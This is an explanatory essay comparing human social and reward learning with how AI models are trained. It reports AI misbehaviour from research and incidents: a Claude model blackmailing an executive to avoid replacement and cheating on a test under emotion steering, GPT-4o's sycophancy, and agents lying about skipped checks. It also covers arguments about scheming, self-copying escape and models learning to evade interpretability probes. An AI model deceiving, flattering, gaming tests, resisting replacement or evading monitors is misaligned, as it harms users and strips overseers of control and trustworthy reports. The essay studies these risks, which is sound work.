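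When the largest model read only half of each of two answers, these penalties raised its accuracy at predicting which one people would prefer from 60.1 to 88.9 percent. Its accuracy on complete answers stayed about the same. When a smaller version read a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 where the 8 should be, its score dropped sharply at the mistake and then partly recovered. Using one model for both jobs in PPO reduced peak memory by 27 percent and the time per update by 19 percent, and the resulting language model was just as good. The partial scores were still only approximate forecasts. On a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, a model trained on the same principle scored 44.9, while a much larger one trained on labels for each step scored 78.3.

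Sutskever concedes that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly, which would make the missing critic a superficial difference in learning. But people also use value estimates to decide what to do, which the man with the socks had trouble doing. Someone can avoid an addictive drug they have never tried because they estimate its value before they act. A language model's critic only helps to calculate the weight updates, and developers normally discard it after training. Restoring the critic would therefore improve the training signal without giving the finished model anything like a gut feeling about its plans.

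### Emotion concepts inside Claude

A finished model may still have learned something with a similar effect from human text. Representing how a frustrated customer or a desperate character feels helps a model predict what they will say next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

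The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral conversations. This gave them a direction in the model's activity, which they call an emotion vector. These vectors respond to more than emotional words. The "terrified" vector was more active when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000, although the rest of the message was the same and cheerful.

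To test whether the vectors affect behavior, the researchers added them to the model's internal activity or subtracted them. They first had the model choose between activities in pairs and gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been choosing an activity half the time, the first change would raise that to about 77 percent and the second would lower it to about 15 percent.

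Two other tests concerned misbehavior. In one, an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model for this test because the final version too often recognized that it was being tested. In the other, the model has to add up lists of numbers faster than any honest method allows. It can cheat with a formula that works on the test lists but gives wrong answers on many others.

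| Change to the model's activity | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The "desperate" vector also rose without any intervention as the model's honest attempts kept failing, and fell after a cheat passed the tests. When the researchers strengthened the vector, the model cheated more on the list task, but its written reasoning showed no obvious emotion.

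These vectors don't combine into a single estimate of how well things are going. Strengthening "happy" and strengthening "sad" both reduced blackmail, and the model blackmailed less when "nervous" was strengthened than when it was weakened. Pleasant emotions weren't always safer, since strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to go along with users' mistaken beliefs.

The experiments show that Claude represents emotions and that these representations affect what it does, but Sofroniew and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether it feels anything. The same vectors represent the emotions of Claude, the user and characters in stories, and they mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The researchers found no convincing signal of a character's lasting emotional state, though the model can use earlier parts of a conversation to similar effect.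 The vectors therefore differ from human moods, which can persist while a person reads about something else.

The vectors seem to come mostly from pretraining, because they respond in broadly similar ways before and after later training. Later training did make "brooding" and "gloomy" more active just before Claude's answers, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. A score can therefore change a model's emotional tendencies, but the emotions don't normally act as scores. A person who feels ashamed of cheating learns from the shame even if the cheating worked, whereas if Claude cheats while its "desperate" vector is active and the tests pass, it gets the same reward as for honest work.

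Developers could add a reward for calmness, but Sofroniew and colleagues warn that penalizing a model for showing negative emotion may teach it to hide the emotion. They suggest monitoring the vectors while the model is in use and adding more examples of people handling setbacks well to the pretraining text.

Emotion vectors could also influence training indirectly, by changing which actions the model tries. In transcripts from Claude's reinforcement learning, the "panicked" vector became active when a program got stuck or the data seemed contradictory. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the finished model cheated about 5 percent of the time with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed and about 70 percent with it strongly increased. A group of eight attempts would include at least one cheat about a third of the time at the lower rate and almost always at the higher one. If only cheats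 can pass the tests, stronger "desperate" activation would give GRPO many more chances to reinforce cheating.

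## Is other people's approval the same kind of reward as a rating in AI training?

A person whose joke falls flat at dinner is embarrassed by what the other guests seem to think, even though they lose no food or money. A chatbot also learns from what people think, because raters compare its answers and developers turn the comparisons into a reward. But the person telling the joke knows the guests, will probably meet them again, and may care whether they enjoy the evening.

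### Does approval act as a reward in the brain?

In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, Izuma and colleagues (2008) scanned the brains of 19 people on two days. On the first day, the participants picked cards and won 0, 30 or 60 yen each time. They then filled in personality questionnaires and introduced themselves to a video camera, believing that other people would judge them. In the second scan, they saw words supposedly chosen by these people to describe them, but the researchers had chosen the words so that everyone received the same praise. Praise and money both activated the striatum, in overlapping areas.

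Overlap is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because separate groups of neurons can lie side by side in the same region. Physical pain and social rejection also activate the same regions, but later work found different patterns of activity within them. In *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, Wake and Izuma (2017) therefore reanalyzed the data from the 19 participants. They trained a program to distinguish a large win from no win using activity patterns in the left caudate, part of the striatum. The same program then distinguished strong praise from no praise with 59.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the left putamen, which had also responded to both rewards, the patterns for money and praise were not significantly similar. The brain may therefore treat praise and money partly alike, but the evidence is modest and comes from few people.

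If company is rewarding in itself, people who go without it should start to crave it. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova, Wang and colleagues (2020) had 40 sociable adults spend ten hours alone, without email, social media or fiction. On another day the same people fasted for ten hours. After the day alone, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than at the start. They rated their craving for company at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for food after the fast.

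The brain scan results were less clear. The researchers showed participants pictures of their favorite foods and social activities and measured the response in the midbrain region that contains most dopamine neurons. Food pictures produced a stronger response after fasting than after isolation, but the response to social pictures didn't differ significantly between the two days. It did differ when they looked only at the points in each person's midbrain that responded most to reward and novelty. Even there, neither fasting nor isolation raised the response significantly above its level on an ordinary day. The clearest change was a weaker response to food after a day alone.

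Tomova and colleagues also relied on pictures and self-reports, and did not test whether lonely people would work or pay for company. A second experiment, *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, found that isolation increased the desire for contact, but fasting had almost twice as large an effect on hunger. People seem to miss company in a way that resembles hunger, though less strongly and less uniformly over a single day.

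Likes on social media are the closest thing in ordinary life to a rating. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analyzed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. Instagram users posted again about 18 percent sooner, or roughly eight hours sooner, when they had recently been getting likes at a high rate. To test whether likes caused this, the researchers had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and gave them likes from invented users. Participants waited about 11 percent longer between posts when they were getting 0 to 9 likes per post than when they were getting 10 to 19.

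In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, however, Georgia Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) found that a mixture of reward learning and habit best described the posting of 2,696 Twitter users, and that the most frequent posters showed more signs of habit. Both projects measured how soon people posted again, which is little evidence of whether likes changed what they cared about.

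### Learning for someone else's benefit

People also learn from rewards that go to others. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (Lockwood, Apps and colleagues, 2016), participants chose between symbols that had different chances of earning a reward for themselves, for another person or for no one. They learned to earn rewards for the other person, but more slowly than for themselves. More empathic participants learned faster for the other person. A region deep in the front of the brain, the subgenual anterior cingulate, signaled prediction errors only when the reward was for someone else.

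*Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning* (Cutler, Wittmann and colleagues, 2021) ruled out hope of gratitude as a motive in a similar game with 152 adults. Each participant saw only the other player's gloved hand, waving from behind a door, and knew that this player would never find out about the choices. Younger adults still learned to earn money for the stranger, though more slowly than for themselves. Adults aged 60 to 80 learned about equally fast for both.

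But both age groups also learned when the points went to no one, so some of the learning must have come from following the instructions or from the satisfaction of getting the answer right. The participants may also have wondered what the experimenters would think of them. The game shows that people care who benefits, but it doesn't explain why they care.

Brain scans fit the idea that the relationship matters too. According to the review *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, the striatum responds when people give to charity or watch someone else succeed. When people share winnings, it responds most if they share with a close friend, less with a stranger, and least with a computer.

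### Two drives that could explain this

Byrnes hypothesizes that two innate drives, which he calls sympathy reward and approval reward, lie behind much of human social behavior. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, he says that nobody yet knows how this part of the human reward function works.

Sympathy reward comes from believing that someone you care about is well, and it turns negative when you believe they are suffering. Because it depends on what you believe, the person can be far away. Byrnes traces this reward to what he calls a "compassion / spite circuit", which can also make an enemy's suffering feel good. Wake and Izuma found possible evidence of such spite. In all four parts of the striatum they examined, activity patterns when participants received strong praise resembled those when they saw someone else receive only faint praise. This result was exploratory, and the participants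 had no particular reason to dislike the other person.

Approval reward comes from believing that people you like or admire think well of you. In *Reward function design*, Byrnes gives the example of someone whose friends like baggy jeans. That person feels a little pride when putting on a pair, and a little more when mocking a stranger in skinny jeans, because both times they briefly imagine their friends' approval. Imagined approval is weaker than real approval but always available, and Byrnes guesses that some people turn to it 10,000 times a day.

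The two drives would make people care about things that a purely selfish learner would only know about. Suppose you see Ahmed queuing for ice cream. A person without social drives learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and joins it only if they want some. Most people also feel slightly drawn to do what Ahmed is doing, especially if they admire him. Understanding other people isn't enough to produce this feeling, since a hunter can think carefully about what an animal wants and believes without feeling drawn to copy it.

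A simpler explanation is that babies learn to want approval because it comes with food and warmth, just as the child in the earlier example learned to get excited at the ice cream truck's tune. If so, approval should gradually lose its appeal for someone who has gained nothing else from it for years, whereas an innate reward should last. Researchers could separate the two proposed drives by giving people good news about a friend that doesn't affect their own reputation and checking whether the brain signals a reward. It would be stronger evidence if silencing a group of cells in an animal's hypothalamus removed its response to a companion's distress but left its other social rewards intact. None of the experiments above separates the two drives. Izuma's participants received praise from strangers, not from people they admired, and Cutler's may have been imagining approval while they earned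 money for someone else.

Studying people who respond weakly to others' distress is the closest we can come to removing one of these drives in people. Among the older adults in Cutler and colleagues' game, those who reported less empathy and guilt learned more slowly when playing for the stranger, with a correlation of −0.33. The younger adults did not show this pattern. People with these traits also tend to learn poorly from punishments and losses, according to *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior*, so they differ in more than sympathy.

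*Anterior cingulate cortex* (Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps, 2020) discusses an experiment in which Basile and colleagues removed this part of the brain from monkeys. The monkeys could no longer learn which actions helped others, but they continued to perform the helpful actions they had learned before. The signal from this region thus seems to be needed for learning a helpful habit but not for keeping it.

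### How comparisons become a score

A reward model scores answers so that the difference between two scores gives the chance that a rater will prefer one answer to the other:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent predicted chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices more probable. Suppose raters see many pairs of answers that differ only in that one flatters the user, and they choose the flattering one 60 percent of the time. With the best-fitting scores, the flattering answer is 0.405 higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.405) is about 0.6.

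Reinforcement learning can turn raters' slight preference for flattery into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose six in ten raters prefer a flattering answer to a plain one, which gives the flattering answer a score 0.405 higher. Suppose also that the model starts out flattering the user in half its answers, and that the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1. The best trade-off between score and penalty then multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so the model flatters the user in 98 percent of its answers.

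GRPO can even remove the strength of the raters' preference from the training signal. If four of eight attempts flatter and the other four are equally good but plain, the weights are +1 and −1 whether raters prefer flattery 60 or 90 percent of the time. In practice, answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and length, which weakens this effect.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants showed sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In the human comparisons they studied, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

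### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of the model's extravagant praise. It complimented a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick and congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

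OpenAI published a detailed explanation on May 2. The update had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that the notes ChatGPT keeps about a person between conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

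Adding a second reward could make training favor flattery over honesty, even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 7 points and a flattering one 5, while a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 2 and 5. The honest answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but once developers add the two rewards together, the flattering answer scores higher, 10 to 9.

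Before the update's release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release, even when the metrics looked good.

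This explanation fits what we know about raters, but OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that removed only the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from that reward rather than from the other changes.

Sycophancy continued after the rollback. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 49 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for the models people use now. In experiments with about 2,400 people, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The more lasting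 problem is that users gave higher ratings to answers that made them less willing to repair a conflict.

### Where approval and ratings part ways

| | Approval from people in one's life | A rating in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | People whose opinions matter more or less to the learner | Hired raters, users, or a model trained to predict their choices |
| Relationship | Often lasts for years, and the learner needs these people | Usually none |
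| What it responds to | What others see, and often what they find out later | What the answer looks like when the rater reads it |
| Does the other person's welfare count separately? | Yes, if people have something like sympathy reward | Only if developers add a score for it |

People partly choose whose approval affects them. They may value a few critical words from a teacher they admire more than a stranger's compliments, and give less weight to praise from someone who wants a favor. In AI training, only the developers can make that adjustment. If they took ratings only from people who value blunt criticism, the reward model would score bluntness higher and the finished model would be blunter. If they make no adjustment, a thumbs-up from someone in the middle of a mental health crisis counts as much as any other.

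Flattery is riskier in a lasting relationship. Someone who encourages a friend to put their savings into a hopeless business may lose the friend when the business fails. A rater usually judges the advice before anyone has acted on it and never hears what happened. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If developers asked users to rate the advice again a month later, the new rating could reflect whether the advice worked.

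Like a rating, approval from friends and family depends on appearances. A child who hides a broken vase, for example, avoids a scolding. But parents have years to notice a pattern of hiding things, while a rater may have minutes. This difference is one of degree, and developers can narrow it by giving raters more time and better tools for checking answers.

People can also feel good or bad about how the other person fares, and this makes the clearest difference to which values form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that praising a friend's flawed business plan earns 8 points of approval and criticizing it earns 6. A learner rewarded only by approval learns to praise the plan. For a person who also expects to feel 5 points of distress at the friend's ruin, praise is worth only 3, so honest criticism is more rewarding. Developers could add a score for how users fare later, but it would have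 to rely on something they can measure.

A language model might care about users even if it was never rewarded for doing so. Byrnes thinks today's chatbots get their kindness mostly from the people whose text they learned from, and that this kindness is some evidence that they are not secretly indifferent. If so, the model can already play both kind and flattering characters before it is rated, and ratings could strengthen either.

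People with both drives also flatter. In the example, if the friend's ruin would cause only 1 point of distress, praise is worth 7 and is again the more rewarding choice. Sympathy is often that weak toward strangers or rivals, and the desire for approval can push people in the same direction as a rating. Courtiers praise bad kings, and the person in baggy jeans mocks a stranger to impress friends. Byrnes thinks approval reward leads to status-seeking as well as good behavior.

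Social media may bring out more of this, because likes resemble ratings: they often come from strangers, soon after a post, and are based on what is on the screen. Lindström and colleagues mention the argument that likes encourage people to express moral outrage, and think reward learning could explain this effect. People also differ in how much such rewards attract them. In *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, people whose brains responded more to gains in their own reputation than to gains in other people's used social media more. If likes do make people more outraged or more eager to please, part of the problem with AI ratings would lie in how people give approval, and a learner with human drives could have the same problem.

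## Does it matter that human rewards respond to thoughts as well as acts?

Suppose someone you admire makes a confusing remark, and an hour later you realize it was a compliment. You feel pleased, although you are alone and nothing around you has changed. Byrnes uses this example in *Social drives 1* (2025) to show that the brain can deliver a reward in response to a thought. By contrast, a program that tests a model's code during training can respond only to the code.

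Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the learner's visible behavior and the state of the world, after the school of psychology that studied what animals do and left out what they think. The score in a video game is behaviorist, and so is a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers. Other reward functions also depend on what the learner is thinking, and Byrnes believes the human drives for sympathy and approval work this way. He argues that this difference affects whether a learner comes to value honesty or only learns to avoid getting caught.

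### How a penalty for lying can teach secrecy

*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that because a lie is penalized only if someone notices it, the rewards support "don't lie" most of the time but "don't lie if you might get caught" all of the time. A learner has to break a rule at least occasionally to learn that breaking it is penalized, and no overseer notices every violation, especially in borderline cases.

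Suppose a coding agent can claim to have run a check that it skipped. Using invented numbers, say the false claim earns 2 points if the grader misses it and loses 10 if the grader catches it. On half the tasks, the grader catches 90 percent of false claims, so their average score is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.8. On the other half, the grader catches only 5 percent, so the average is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = +1.4.

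| What the agent does | Closely checked tasks | Loosely checked tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always lies | −8.8 | +1.4 | −3.7 |
| Lies only on loosely checked tasks | 0 | +1.4 | +0.7 |

A penalty of more than 38 would make lying unprofitable on the loosely checked tasks too. But if the grader caught only one lie in 1,000 on another kind of task, the penalty there would have to be about 2,000.

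Byrnes expects small violations to grow into larger ones. Flattery would lead to manipulation, and leaving out a detail barely worth mentioning would lead to covering one's tracks. He thinks the end result is scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to do something very harmful. For example, an AI might want to secretly copy itself onto the internet. A copy with its own money and computers would help with almost any goal, even writing a good scientific paper, since it could run extra experiments or hire ghostwriters.

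The claim is about what the AI would want to do, whether or not it ever gets the chance. Byrnes compares the AI to a child who enjoys being high up on a play structure and then wants to go to outer space. Keeping the child out of space is easy, but preventing the wish would mean keeping the child off every hill and tree. The AI may not think explicitly about getting caught. In *Self-dialogue* (2025), Byrnes argues both sides of the question, and both sides agree that the AI might just dislike the kinds of cheating that people can recognize, but not the rest.

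Developers could set traps that seem to offer the AI a chance to escape, and penalize it for trying. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doubts that it would remove the AI's desire to escape. A prisoner who has been caught and punished several times would still leave if a riot left the front door open and a bus was waiting outside. Someone who buys a bad scone learns that this scone was bad, but still likes good ones. The prison example is weaker than it looks, because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, and it is disputed whether training would give an AI such a desire.

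### An unseen spider and some distant aliens

A large spider is dangerous both when it is in view and when it has just crawled behind the couch. The genome can build a circuit that detects the visible spider by its shape and movement, but it has no direct way to detect the hidden one. At first, the thought of the hidden spider may be frightening because it resembles the sight of one. Suppose this resemblance gives the thought an estimated value of −8, the thought brings no punishment of its own, and each update corrects half the error. The estimate then goes from −8 to −4, −2 and −1. As the thought becomes less frightening, a person could relieve their fear of a spider they see by closing their eyes.

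In Byrnes's account, believing that a spider is near is itself unpleasant. If the belief brings a reward of −8 each time, an estimate of −8 is correct and doesn't fade. But some of the fear could also persist as an ordinary prediction of what comes next, because hidden spiders sometimes reappear.

Another of Byrnes's examples rules out this explanation. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button. Pressing it will put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien so far away that nothing there could ever affect him, and in return the being will prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV, so he presses it. The offers get worse each day until, on day 10, the button would vaporize a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know if he pressed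 it.

A learner rewarded only for visible results would have no reason to stop pressing, since each press brings a benefit and nothing that its reward function penalizes. Byrnes does have a reason to stop, because he finds it unpleasant to think about the aliens' suffering, which he compares to stubbing a toe. An AI that breaks rules unnoticed is in the same position as the learner, so its rewards push it toward worse and worse deals.

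Some people would keep pressing. One commenter on the essay pointed out that for most of history, people who lived alongside slaves rarely objected to slavery. The commenter argued that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, which can extend compassion to beings that nobody's instincts evolved to protect. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to. His example works if even a few people would refuse, because they would show that a learning brain can acquire such a value and keep it.

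### A predictor that works when nobody is there

The innate circuits have to respond to news like "Xiu thinks you're cute" even though they have no access to learned concepts. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), also by Byrnes, proposes a solution that starts with simple brainstem detectors for human faces, voices and movement. Together they switch on a signal that roughly means "a person is here".

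Elsewhere in the brain, a predictor learns which thoughts usually accompany this signal. Once it has learned enough, it can switch the signal on by itself, so thinking of a friend has some of the same effect as seeing one.

This arrangement would soon fail if the predictor never stopped learning. Suppose its response to thoughts of a friend starts at 1 and halves with each thought that occurs while the friend is away, because the detectors register nobody. After twenty such thoughts, the response would be about one-millionth. Byrnes proposes that the predictor learns only when a person is present. At other times it still responds to thoughts of people, but its learning rate is zero.

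Compassion also requires information about how the other person feels. Byrnes suggests that when the signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily feelings. A second predictor, which has learned to recognize a person's own pleasure and distress, then responds to the feelings that person imagines in someone else. The person feels compassion for a friend or spite toward an enemy, and feels either more strongly when the encounter seems more important.

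The same arrangement can also preserve mistakes. If the idea of a spider is enough to cause fear, seeing thousands of harmless spiders may not correct the fear, because each prediction of fear produces the fear that confirms it. Byrnes thinks this is why some people need carefully designed exposure therapy to lose a phobia.

Neuroscience supports the parts of this proposal better than the whole. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors because nearly all animals behave differently toward their own species. He is also confident about the predictors, which he places mostly in the amygdala and nearby regions. He calls the compassion circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the "person" signal is, and he doesn't know which neurons distinguish friends from enemies. The 2026 version of the proposal is still a preprint.

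Evidence from animals doesn't settle the matter. In one experiment, rats freed a trapped companion, but only when they felt friendly toward it. Byrnes acknowledges that a simpler, behaviorist reward could explain such results. For example, rats might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. To find the proposed circuit, he suggests locating a face detector in the brainstem, tracing which cells it connects to, and studying each in turn.

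Beren Millidge has a rival explanation for empathy that needs no special circuit. He thinks the brain learns to predict reward from its own experience, and the predictions carry over to other people because their situations resemble one's own. Seeing someone else hurt would then feel bad for the same reason expecting to get hurt does. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. He also argues that a desire fades when it stops predicting reward, so empathy that began as a mistaken generalization shouldn't last. If Millidge is right, an AI with ordinary rewards might develop empathy without any special design.

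### Would training favor honesty anyway?

Byrnes doubts that a learner would settle on "don't lie" just because it is simpler than "don't lie unless you can get away with it". He argues that learners handle exceptions well when the exceptions are rewarded. If MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, can learn that touching Pac-Man's ghosts is bad except when they turn blue, a more capable system can learn when lying is safe. He thinks a preference for simple rules would matter only if the rewards fit both rules equally well.

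Graders don't have to be perfect to make them fit equally well. With the numbers in the table, lying gets less reward on average than honesty once the grader notices more than one lie in six. A commenter on Byrnes's essay similarly argued that AI assistants that help people grade need only be good enough that the model can't systematically exploit them. Each trusted assistant could then help oversee a slightly more capable successor. Byrnes rewrote part of the essay in response and conceded that assistants might keep an equally capable model from going too far toward scheming. He still expects the model to learn that some violations go unnoticed, and to want to commit them.

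A model can lie selectively only if it can tell which tasks the grader will check closely. If it can't, never lying earns more reward than always lying. Random inspections could therefore favor honesty even if they missed many lies. More capable models will probably get better at telling when people are checking, which would weaken this protection.

The optimist in *Self-dialogue* argues that honesty usually earns reward, so the learner should come to like honesty even if it also likes getting away with things. One motive can override another, just as someone who enjoys comfort won't seriously hurt a person to get a slightly better chair. The pessimist cites an effect that Kamin found in rats. If "what the grader will notice" predicts the reward more accurately than honesty does, the learner will gradually credit the reward to that instead. This reply assumes that training lasts long enough,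 and includes enough unnoticed violations, for the better predictor to replace honesty.

The optimist also suggests that if parts of a network were devoted to secret plans, training would reuse them for something more useful. The pessimist points out that language models can still remember an obscure street name in Minnesota after billions of further training examples that never mention it. People, too, can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it.

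Rewards also cover a limited period. If a model gets its score at the end of a one-day task, training can't directly reward a plot that succeeds next year. Byrnes agrees that this is true of much of today's training, but expects future AI to plan further ahead than its rewards reach, as people do. For example, his ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expects rewards to cover longer periods, because many valuable tasks could take a year or more.

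Today's language models get most of their competence from pretraining, and Byrnes agrees that this makes them safer. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says that a language model produces an output almost entirely because a person would have written it in similar circumstances. His argument mainly concerns a future AI that learns and plans much as a brain does. Such an AI would produce the output because doing so was part of its plan. He extends the argument to language models only if reinforcement learning comes to supply most of their competence.

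That share is growing, as a commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) pointed out. Models trained with automatic checkers have already lied and cheated, which concerns Byrnes, although the lies of OpenAI's o3 were obvious enough for developers to train away. The commenter also said that optimists could expect a model built on human imitation to keep human-like goals as it becomes more capable. Byrnes disagrees, and in the essay he predicts, despite the evidence from humans and current models, that without new techniques superintelligent AI will lie and steal whenever doing so benefits it.

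Evidence that a model lied in a test wouldn't show that it had learned to value not getting caught. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language. It takes the risk of scheming seriously but asks for proper control conditions, clearer theories and less talk of human-like mental states without good reason. A direct test of Byrnes's argument would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and penalties, with the grader noticing the same overall share of lies from each. Only one copy would be able to tell in advance which tasks the grader checks closely. If Byrnes is right, that copy should lie more than the other on new tasks that seem unmonitored.

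### Rewards from inside a model

Engineers already use one kind of reward that depends on a learner's internal state. A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for encountering things it predicts badly. For example, an agent might earn 5 points if its forecast of the next screen in a game is off by 5 units. The bonus shrinks as its forecasts improve. Rewards of this kind helped agents win *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player has to do many things right before scoring any points.

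Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an AI harder to align, even though it isn't a behaviorist reward. Giving the reward function access to the learner's thoughts therefore isn't enough to align an AI, because the result depends on which thoughts the function favors.

The obvious way to reward a language model for its thoughts is to use interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activity represents. A probe is a simple program that reads this activity and estimates, for instance, how likely it is that the model is being deceptive. Developers could subtract that estimate from the reward. Byrnes considers this in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with the usual objection that it is almost certainly a bad idea for today's models. Training against a probe can make the model less deceptive, but it can also make deception harder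 for the probe to detect, and developers would then lose a tool they need for checking the model. Rewarding a model for its visible reasoning can likewise teach it to change the reasoning it shows.

Byrnes thinks the brain partly avoids this problem by updating beliefs and desires separately. When someone learns that a friend is in pain, the social reward changes what they want, while their beliefs are still updated by what they see and hear. The reward doesn't directly train the brain to represent the friend's pain in a form that the innate circuit would miss. In a language model, the same weights hold both information about the world and behavioral tendencies, so a reward update can alter the activity that the probe reads. One commenter suggested restricting these updates to the parts of a model responsible for its desires, but it isn't clear that a language model has such parts.

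Some researchers are trying to use internal activity in training anyway. Goodfire, an interpretability company, complains in *Intentional design* that developers can't steer a model during training and instead have to train it, test it, adjust the setup and start again. It wants to use interpretability to correct models as they train. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* supports such research but describes the field as early, and its author doesn't trust any existing lie detector. Nobody yet knows how well these methods will work, or whether training against one probe would also make other interpretability tools unreliable.

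How developers use the probe may matter. If they calculate weight updates by working backward through it, each update directly targets the activity the probe measures. If they use only its final score, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the model can reduce the score only by trial and error. A commenter on the essay considers the second method less worrying, though it could still stop the probe from working.

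A commenter on Byrnes's defense describes one encouraging result. According to the commenter, researchers trained a detector of made-up claims together with a small add-on to a language model, and the model became more cautious in its claims, although they hadn't trained it to be. But this came from joint training, and the detector's output wasn't a reward, so it is only indirect evidence about what such a reward would do.

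Rewards that respond to thoughts can fail in people, too. Another commenter objected that a learner might apply "Follow the rules unless you can get away with it" to thoughts as well as acts, if it can avoid the thoughts that trigger a penalty. Byrnes partly agrees. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and the easiest relief is often to look away and think about something else. People may also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or doing fine. Byrnes thinks people still pay attention to suffering friends partly out of love, partly because anxiety keeps drawing their thoughts back, and partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

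## Does it matter how reward is combined with learning to predict?

People who look away from a stranger's suffering feel some relief, but they also learn less about the stranger. Reward steers people's attention and actions like this from birth, so it affects what they learn to predict. A language model, by contrast, first does nearly all of its learning by predicting text about people's lives, and developers then use rewards to adjust the result.

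### Two orders of learning

Babies are drawn to faces from their first weeks, long before knowing about faces is of much practical use to them. Suppose a baby finds its grandmother's face rewarding to look at. By looking, the baby learns what her eyebrows do just before she laughs. Later it discovers that squealing makes her laugh, so it squeals more and gets more chances to learn how she reacts. A baby less attracted to faces might watch the ceiling fan instead and learn to predict how it moves. The two babies would end up differing in what they know as well as what they want, even if they had spent their days in the same room.

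What people know affects which rewards they find. Someone who never learned how to start a conversation may not think to try it at a party, and so may never discover whether they would enjoy it.

A language model might be pretrained on a novel in which a nurse tells a dying man that he will recover. Pretraining makes the nurse's next word more probable, whether the lie is kind or cruel. The model's predictions don't affect which page it sees next, which might be from the memoir of a nurse who always told patients the truth. The model learns to continue both. Months later, developers give it questions about illnesses, and a reward model scores honest answers higher. These updates make the honest nurse's manner more probable, but the model could already write in either manner before the first reward.

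Byrnes emphasizes in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining turns observations directly into behavior. If the next letter in a text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" itself. A brain can't turn observations into behavior this way, because predicting the sound of a word differs from sending the mouth the commands that produce it. People do copy each other, but in Byrnes's account they do so because their rewards make them want to. You are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does, and less likely if someone you despise does, whereas a pretrained model imitates both people without wanting to be like either.

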